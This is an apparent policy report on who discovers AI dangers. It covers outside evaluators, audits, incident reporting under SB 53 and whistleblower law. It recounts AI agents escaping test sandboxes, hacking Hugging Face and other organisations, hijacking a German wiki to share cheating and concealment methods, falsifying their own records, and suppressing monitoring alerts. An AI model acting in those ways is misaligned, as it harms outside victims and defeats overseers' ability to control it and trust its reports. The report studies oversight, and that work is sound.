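METR doesn't charge developers for these assessments, and in August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still needs the companies to give it access to their models and records, and no law requires any of them to do so again.

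METR says in a footnote to the OpenAI investigation that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders study the next incident, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes similar admissions about a pilot study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

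METR was probably right to accept these terms in a pilot, because the alternative may have been no study at all. It deserves credit for publishing them. But the admissions mean that outside evaluators not only have less information but also aren't fully neutral, because their need for access affects what they say and what they get to see next time.

The engineer is under more pressure than an outside evaluator because she depends on the company for her income. But she already has her finding when she starts to worry about her job, whereas an evaluator who has offended the company may never get the access needed to make the finding.

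### What outsiders do better

Given enough access, outsiders can find things that insiders have missed. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee found others at OpenAI. The people who design a monitor may share assumptions about how an agent would try to evade it, and a newcomer may not. But in both cases, the company had decided which part of its systems needed attention.

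Outsiders can also contradict a company in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. An employee could have made the same criticism in a meeting, but customers and officials would probably never have heard it.

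The risk report that Anthropic published in August is a better example, because only someone with access to a private document could see what was wrong. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, which read both versions, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

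Outside investigators can compare companies, which hardly any employee can do. The four-company study concluded that AI agents inside frontier developers could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. Someone at Google might suspect this of Google's agents but would have little idea whether it was also true of Meta's. METR gave up some of this advantage by avoiding comparisons between the companies, since a regulator would like to know which is the most careless.

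Outsiders who work from published documents don't need anyone's permission. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

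The company couldn't redact this complaint or punish the Midas Project by withholding access. But the method can only reveal conflicts between things a company has already made public, so it works best on companies that publish detailed promises. It is also better at revealing broken promises than new dangers. The engineer's finding, for example, appears in no published document, so outsiders couldn't discover it by reading what the company has published.

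### Why evaluators can still rank second

Ganz and Koch rank evaluators second only to insiders, which is compatible with everything above. Evaluators do not share the developer's conflict of interest. This makes them better at judging and reporting a danger once they know of it, but not at noticing one. The size of their disadvantage depends on the danger.

| Danger | Who is likely to notice it first | What an outsider would need |
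|---|---|---|
| A released model helps people make weapons | Employees, or outsiders who test it | Expertise, and permission to ask dangerous questions |
| A model misbehaves during internal use | Employees | The logs, and a reason to ask for them |
| A public risk report is more reassuring than the private one | Employees who have read both | The private report |
| A company breaks a promise in its framework | Employees, or anyone who reads its documents | Documents with enough detail |
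| Several companies share a weakness | Evaluators who work with all of them | Similar access at each |

The engineer's danger belongs in the first row, where outsiders have a good chance of finding it. But a company may suspend the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens, and its filters may block answers that a more skilled attacker could get.

Once an employee has found the danger, an outside evaluator may be more useful to her than a colleague. An organisation with biologists on its staff could run the controlled trial that she can't run alone. It could also say whether other companies' models give the same help, so officials would know whether withdrawing this one would make much difference.

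For this to work, the employee has to be able to talk to the evaluator. That may be risky even when the company has invited the evaluator. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR.

### Audits and evaluations required by law

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 mainly examine procedure, especially whether the company has done what it promised in its framework. If the engineer's employer had run every biological test it promised and the tests had missed the danger, the auditor could still find nothing wrong.

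The Illinois audits remove one weakness of voluntary evaluation, which a company can avoid by not inviting anyone. They could also support employees. If a framework required managers to answer every report of a severe risk in writing, an auditor could ask to see the answers.

The European Code comes closer to testing the models themselves. Besides assessing its model itself, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators do so, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access for research, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. That would help the outside biologist a great deal, because filters would no longer hide what the model can do. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and most of them will see the model but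 not the company's internal records.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who grant more access can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose more thorough audits covering the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors could interview staff and see training processes and governance records.

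The proposal grades audits on four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. The lowest level is the best current practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors cannot currently rule out such deception.

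Two of their recommendations apply to the engineer's case: an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and auditors should monitor models continuously instead of visiting once a year. She made her discovery three weeks after release, when an auditor who had approved the original assessment would normally have moved on. Under this system the approval would lapse, but only once the auditor heard of her finding.

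Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on their clients. They would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. METR's example suggests adding a rule about access, because an auditor who charges nothing may still hesitate to offend a company that can choose another auditor next year.

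### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun working with this access, and said the aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR employees have workspace in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside all frontier laboratories.

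OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from the pledge.

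The terms for outside investigators vary. METR may set its own priorities, but only for one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert OpenAI's controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the work's conditions and limits as essential. By early December, Apollo was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo said the change might leave it unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards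 would detect this.

Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because staff can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't publish rumours. But if the safety engineer told an Apollo researcher about her finding, and the logs that would prove it fell outside the agreed access, Apollo could publish the finding only if OpenAI attested to it.

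If a company gave outside evaluators all the access an employee has, they would avoid several of the disadvantages METR had in August. They could search the logs themselves, stay for months and learn from colleagues which questions to ask. They might also hear in conversation that somebody is worried, which they wouldn't learn from a data request.

Deeper access does little to reduce redaction. METR's most heavily redacted work was at Anthropic, where it had some of its deepest access. This is likely to recur, because when outsiders see more secrets, their reports will contain more that the company wants to remove. Giving a regulator a confidential version would help, because at least one public body could then read the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending full reports to regulators in some cases.

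As long as the arrangement is voluntary, outside evaluators' access still depends on the company's goodwill. A company that can narrow a pilot in its first month can also decline to repeat it. Legislation could prevent that if it gave evaluators a right of access and fixed the grounds for redaction. A law that only required companies to host evaluators would leave the present problems mostly unsolved.

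Deeper access also has risks. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may come to share their assumptions. Thieves could also target evaluators to get a developer's secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer may therefore worry about giving its secrets to a small non-profit even if it has nothing to hide.

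### What employees miss

No employee sees everything either, so the evaluator's partial view should be compared with another partial view. A safety engineer knows her own test but may never have seen the security logs, the customer complaints or the version of the risk report that went to the board. Large developers restrict information internally, partly to prevent leaks, and those restrictions may well tighten as the models become more valuable.

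OpenAI's staff did not fully understand the Hugging Face incident either. They were still investigating it when the outsiders visited, and METR says the company's understanding kept changing along with METR's. An investigator who has talked to nine researchers and searched more than a thousand transcripts may understand parts of an incident better than any of those researchers. But the investigators began with an attack that other people had already noticed.

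## The Hugging Face incident: who knew, who reported and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Some OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour in May.

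### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI gave its account of who had noticed what in a technical report in August. Several state attorneys general were already asking questions, so the company had reason to word it carefully. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI handled the incident, so they did not check this part of the report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
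|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal team observes some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal system | Responders, though leaders do not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
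| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| 19 July | A further alert at OpenAI points to suspicious activity | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

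Employees saw the behaviour more than six weeks before the attack but do not seem to have recognised how dangerous it was. OpenAI does not say which team saw it in May, how the team interpreted it or whom it told. The responders in June worked out that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network, but still thought the test could continue.

The response on 5 July was quite good by the ordinary standards of computer security. Staff took the compromised system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, the next day, told the software's maker about the flaw. But they restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The responders had fixed a weakness in the software but apparently had not asked what the episode implied about the models.

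OpenAI's on-call staff identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but the company says that eight days later the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not even know it existed.

When Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI still did not suspect its own models. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

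Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. In both accounts, OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had spoken publicly.

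OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. OpenAI believes its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the team that saw the agents in May could have given much more notice.

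### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the attack was a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind, deception by a model, has five elements.

They thought one could argue that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which is a form of deception. But they may simply have been using every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigators later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which makes it much harder to argue that there was no deception.

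Another requirement is that the deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents got past controls, but much of that was ordinary hacking, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. The falsified records are better evidence that deception played this role, if OpenAI relied on them to supervise the agents.

The fourth element excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company or attack a real business.

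The last element, that the manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it potentially more harmful. An attack that injured nobody and cost little is far less harmful than the mass casualties or enormous damage the act describes.

There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI had a duty to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and the agents had engaged in two of them by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But OpenAI's lawyers could reply that what matters under the act is the risk demonstrated by the deception itself, and that falsified test records add little to the risk of a catastrophe. Now that the facts are public, the case for a duty to report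 is stronger than it was in July, but still doubtful.

The damage to Hugging Face might also be enough under the broader reading of "materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the state would still need to show that an attack like this could plausibly have become catastrophic.

California did not take up either argument. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He spoke before OpenAI published its technical report and before METR described the falsified records, so unless OpenAI had told officials more in private, they were judging a milder account of the incident.

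A spokesperson for the office later explained that the state does not want a report of every security incident involving an AI company. That is sensible as a general rule, because large companies deal with stolen passwords and attempted break-ins all the time, and a small office that received a report of each could easily miss the important ones. But in this case the AI company's models were the attackers. The state could require reports of attacks by models without requiring reports of every attack on the companies that make them.

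Even if the act had applied, the public would have learned little more. If the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company's announcement. It would have contained a short statement, which the state would have kept confidential. The gap in the law matters more when a company prefers not to announce an incident.

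European law may not have required a report either. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with more safeguards, so the exemption applies less clearly to it.

### The incidents that came out afterwards

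OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest intrusions took place in April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to the news site The State of AI.

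Nobody was likely to come across these incidents by chance. If each took up a single run, a reviewer reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one. Anthropic found them because it had learned what to look for from a competitor's disclosure.

One company's public report can lead other companies to find dangers in their own models. A developer considering only its own interests would ignore this benefit. A confidential report to the state would not have alerted other companies unless officials had passed on the warning.

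In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios does not say whether Meta or a victim noticed the hacks first.

The next incident became public through a Reuters article published on 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The article reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, using the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents created backups.

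The outside researchers Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, worked out what was happening. They found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They did not need OpenAI's permission because the agents had written on a public website.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that investigators at OpenAI who wanted a wider inquiry had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

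OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had treated the takeover as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, and that it said neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such events. OpenAI had a point about the lack of a clear standard. Even the European Code of Practice, which it has signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a neglected website full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

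After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The lack of a standard doesn't explain that refusal, though no American law required OpenAI to disclose the takeover.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on the takeover, but would not say when it had arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed it before the Reuters story, European officials learned of the takeover while Americans did not; otherwise, the press and the two researchers deserve the credit.

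| Incident | Who found it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim detected the attack; OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour earlier | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic |
| Systems hacked by Meta's models | Not reported | Meta |
| German website | The moderator saw the edits; OpenAI learned of them; outside researchers found them independently | The researchers and Reuters |

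Fortune (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers soon identified several more websites where agents seemingly built by OpenAI had acted without authorisation. Outside investigators are generally at a disadvantage, but agents that act on other people's systems can leave traces that outsiders can find. Still, two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing, so nobody should rely on victims to raise the alarm.

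### California's lawsuit

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. He had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year before, under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported, and sued it on 16 November.

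The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and its heading does not cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed dangerous models without enough protection or monitoring. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53 allows far larger penalties, but only for breaches of its own duties.

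The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's technical report supports the claim that the company missed signs, but does not show that anyone knowingly ignored them. It attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of events. The two sides will probably argue over how much the staff who saw the earlier signs understood, and whether the company should have connected what they saw.

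According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 does not generally require companies to report losses of control that injure nobody, so the state learned the number only after it opened an investigation. That investigation came after the victim of an attack had made the attack public.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents and answering investigators' subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, it weakens the argument that a state can rely on investigations when necessary instead of a broad reporting duty, because a company can dispute each request while it trains its next model.

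Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

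OpenAI published much more about this attack than the law required. A month after its disclosure, it also asked California to strengthen SB 53. But its openness about this incident doesn't refute the allegation that it withheld details of others. No court has yet decided whether the state's claims are true.

The complaint also mentions an event that may come closer than the Hugging Face attack to what SB 53 requires companies to report. In early October, OpenAI said it had found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this met every element of the act's test for deception, OpenAI had to report it. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether it did.

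Other developers face similar claims. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of agents gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database, trying to hack a university library in New Mexico and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

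### Whether a stronger duty would have helped

If California had already adopted the broader reporting duty that Arnold and Llerena recommend, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its responders found on 27 June, because the behaviour was unexpected, involved advanced cyber capabilities and revealed a security failure. California's 15-day deadline would have made the report due on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws would have made it due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack began.

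An early report might not have stopped the attack. The responders thought the test could safely continue, so they might not have considered their findings worth reporting. Even if they had reported them, California's emergency office would have had no clear power to halt the test, and it might not have understood the danger better than OpenAI's leaders did.

The duty to report might have done more good inside the company. Someone would have had to write down what the agents had done, and a senior person would probably have read the report before it went to the state. That person might have asked whether anyone had seen such behaviour before, and learned that a team had noticed it in May. OpenAI could have set up such a review without a law, and is trying to do so with its new escalation rules. A legal duty would make it harder for a company in a hurry to skip the review.

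The employees' moral duty is less help here. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone recognised a grave danger and kept quiet. The team in May had reason to tell someone responsible inside the company, and may have done so. The June responders investigated the alert and gave their honest judgement, which turned out to be wrong. An employee can't warn the public about a danger she hasn't recognised, and protection from retaliation wouldn't have helped her recognise it.

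The German website case better supports those who emphasise employees' duties. If the Reuters account is right, some people at OpenAI understood that the problem might be wider and wanted to investigate further, but met resistance. Nolan describes some of Reuters' sources as OpenAI employees. The researchers had found the agents' messages without these sources' help, but the sources could tell the public that OpenAI had known for weeks. The researchers could only infer this from visits to the site by people apparently connected with the company.

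These incidents can't show how often employees notice dangers first, or how often they speak up. If an employee had persuaded a manager to stop a dangerous test in May, the attack might never have happened, and the public would probably never have heard about the warning. Incidents that become public are therefore more likely to be ones where internal warnings failed or nobody gave any. OpenAI may also have handled the signs worse than other developers would have, or it may just have disclosed more about how it handled them.

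The cyberattack also differs from the safety engineer's discovery because Hugging Face had security staff who could detect the intrusion and a good reason to announce it. If a released model gives someone substantial help with a biological weapon, the eventual victims have no way to notice and may learn of the danger only when somebody uses the weapon. It therefore matters much more whether the engineer reports what she has found and whether her company passes it on.

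## What happens to employees who speak

The safety engineer could tell her manager what she has found, use an anonymous reporting line inside the company, write to California's Attorney General or call a journalist. Whether she does any of these depends partly on what she expects to happen to her afterwards.

### What California law protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of the law to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. An employer that breaks this rule owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, and since 2020 employees who win have also been able to recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

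This doesn't help the engineer much, because a company that sells a model without knowing it is dangerous may not have broken any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, describes a case very like hers. In it, a company's own tests show that a model can help make biological weapons, the company releases it anyway, and section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who tells the government.

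The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) filled part of this gap with section 1107.1, which lets covered employees report catastrophic dangers. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows such a danger. She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

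The list of people the engineer may tell leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. If she used that office's public form to describe a danger that broke no law, section 1107.1 would not clearly protect her. The list also leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and foreign regulators.

A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who reported every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. The act doesn't specify who should run this channel. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends keeping it independent of the company's executives and lawyers, preferably under the board.

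Anonymity may not protect the engineer. She ran the test, so anyone who reads an anonymous report of the result can probably guess that she wrote it. Anonymous reporting is more useful to someone on a large team whose members have all seen the same logs.

If the company fires the engineer, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant a temporary order during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees. These terms are quite favourable to employees. But the $1 million penalties in SB 53 cover breaches of a company's publishing and reporting duties but not retaliation, so she would have to bring the case herself.

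### Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union

Illinois has copied most of section 1107.1, effective January 2027. California's SB 53 already requires the same anonymous channel with the same monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB 315* does go further in letting covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General.

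The state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends, matters more for most staff. It protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. A salesperson in Chicago who came across the engineer's output would therefore have clearer protection than one in San Francisco.

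SB 315 also protects any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI act. Unlike most of the surrounding provisions, this one does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so a court could perhaps apply it to someone who went to a newspaper. The clause meant to exempt employees' reports from public records requests carelessly refers to section 30 of the act, although the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

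Connecticut's protections took effect on 1 October 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) sets a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation, a negligible sum for a frontier developer, though the state's Attorney General can also seek a court order against the company. The act's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade their developer's control, so the act might not protect an employee worried only about that risk.

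New York left whistleblowers out of its AI act, but its general law protects people who report dangers to public health and safety. Ganz and Koch recommend that law's wording to other legislatures.

The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI companies can all use it. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that anyone who used the channel before August 2026 risked retaliation. Since that month, the protections in the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive have covered reports of AI Act breaches. They also cover some people who go public, such as those with reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

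| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can correct the violation |
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered employees who can correct the problem |
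| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Any employee | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, supervisors, officers, board members |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |

An engineer in San Francisco could send her evidence to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, but European law probably couldn't stop a Californian company from firing her. Section 1107.1 doesn't cover reports to the AI Office either, so her main protection would be anonymity.

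### Who is left out

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Ganz and Koch (2025) thought a good lawyer might still argue that the act covers some contractors, but the removal makes that argument difficult. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) calls the protections an illusion mainly because of the late amendments. A company that hires contractors to attack its models may learn about a danger from one of them, and it can then let that person go by not renewing a short contract, without having to fire anyone.

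Outside evaluators lost their protection in the same negotiations. They may be able to use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models.

The legal position of people whose job is to report risks is less clear. Lawyers call the reports they make as part of their work "duty speech", and employers sometimes argue that it isn't whistleblowing because the employee was only doing her job. Section 1102.5 rules out this argument for reports of violations, in a clause that Legalfina reproduces, but section 1107.1 has no such clause. If the engineer reports her finding to her manager, no law has been broken, and the company dismisses her, it could argue that she was only handing in a test result.

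A court should probably reject the argument that SB 53 doesn't protect reports employees make as part of their job. The law covers employees responsible for assessing and managing risk, so if it excluded reports made as part of that work, it would protect almost nothing. But an engineer has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled in her case.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the bill would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover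 reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. No contract could waive these rights. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

The bill protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but probably not those who go to the press or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold accept this limit because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee take valuable secrets to a competitor.

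Supporters of laws that protect employees who speak also point out that such a law places almost no burden on companies, because it doesn't delay releases or require tests. Even some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have welcomed bills of this kind. This may help explain why the law relies so heavily on employees, since it is easier to persuade a legislature to protect people who speak than to persuade it to make companies report.

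But the bill still appears to be in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. It will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

### Contracts, shares and visas

A right to report helps employees less if they have signed a contract promising silence. SB 53 forbids developers from enforcing such a contract against covered employees who make a protected report. In other cases, a judge may refuse to enforce the contract against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI notes that the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet.

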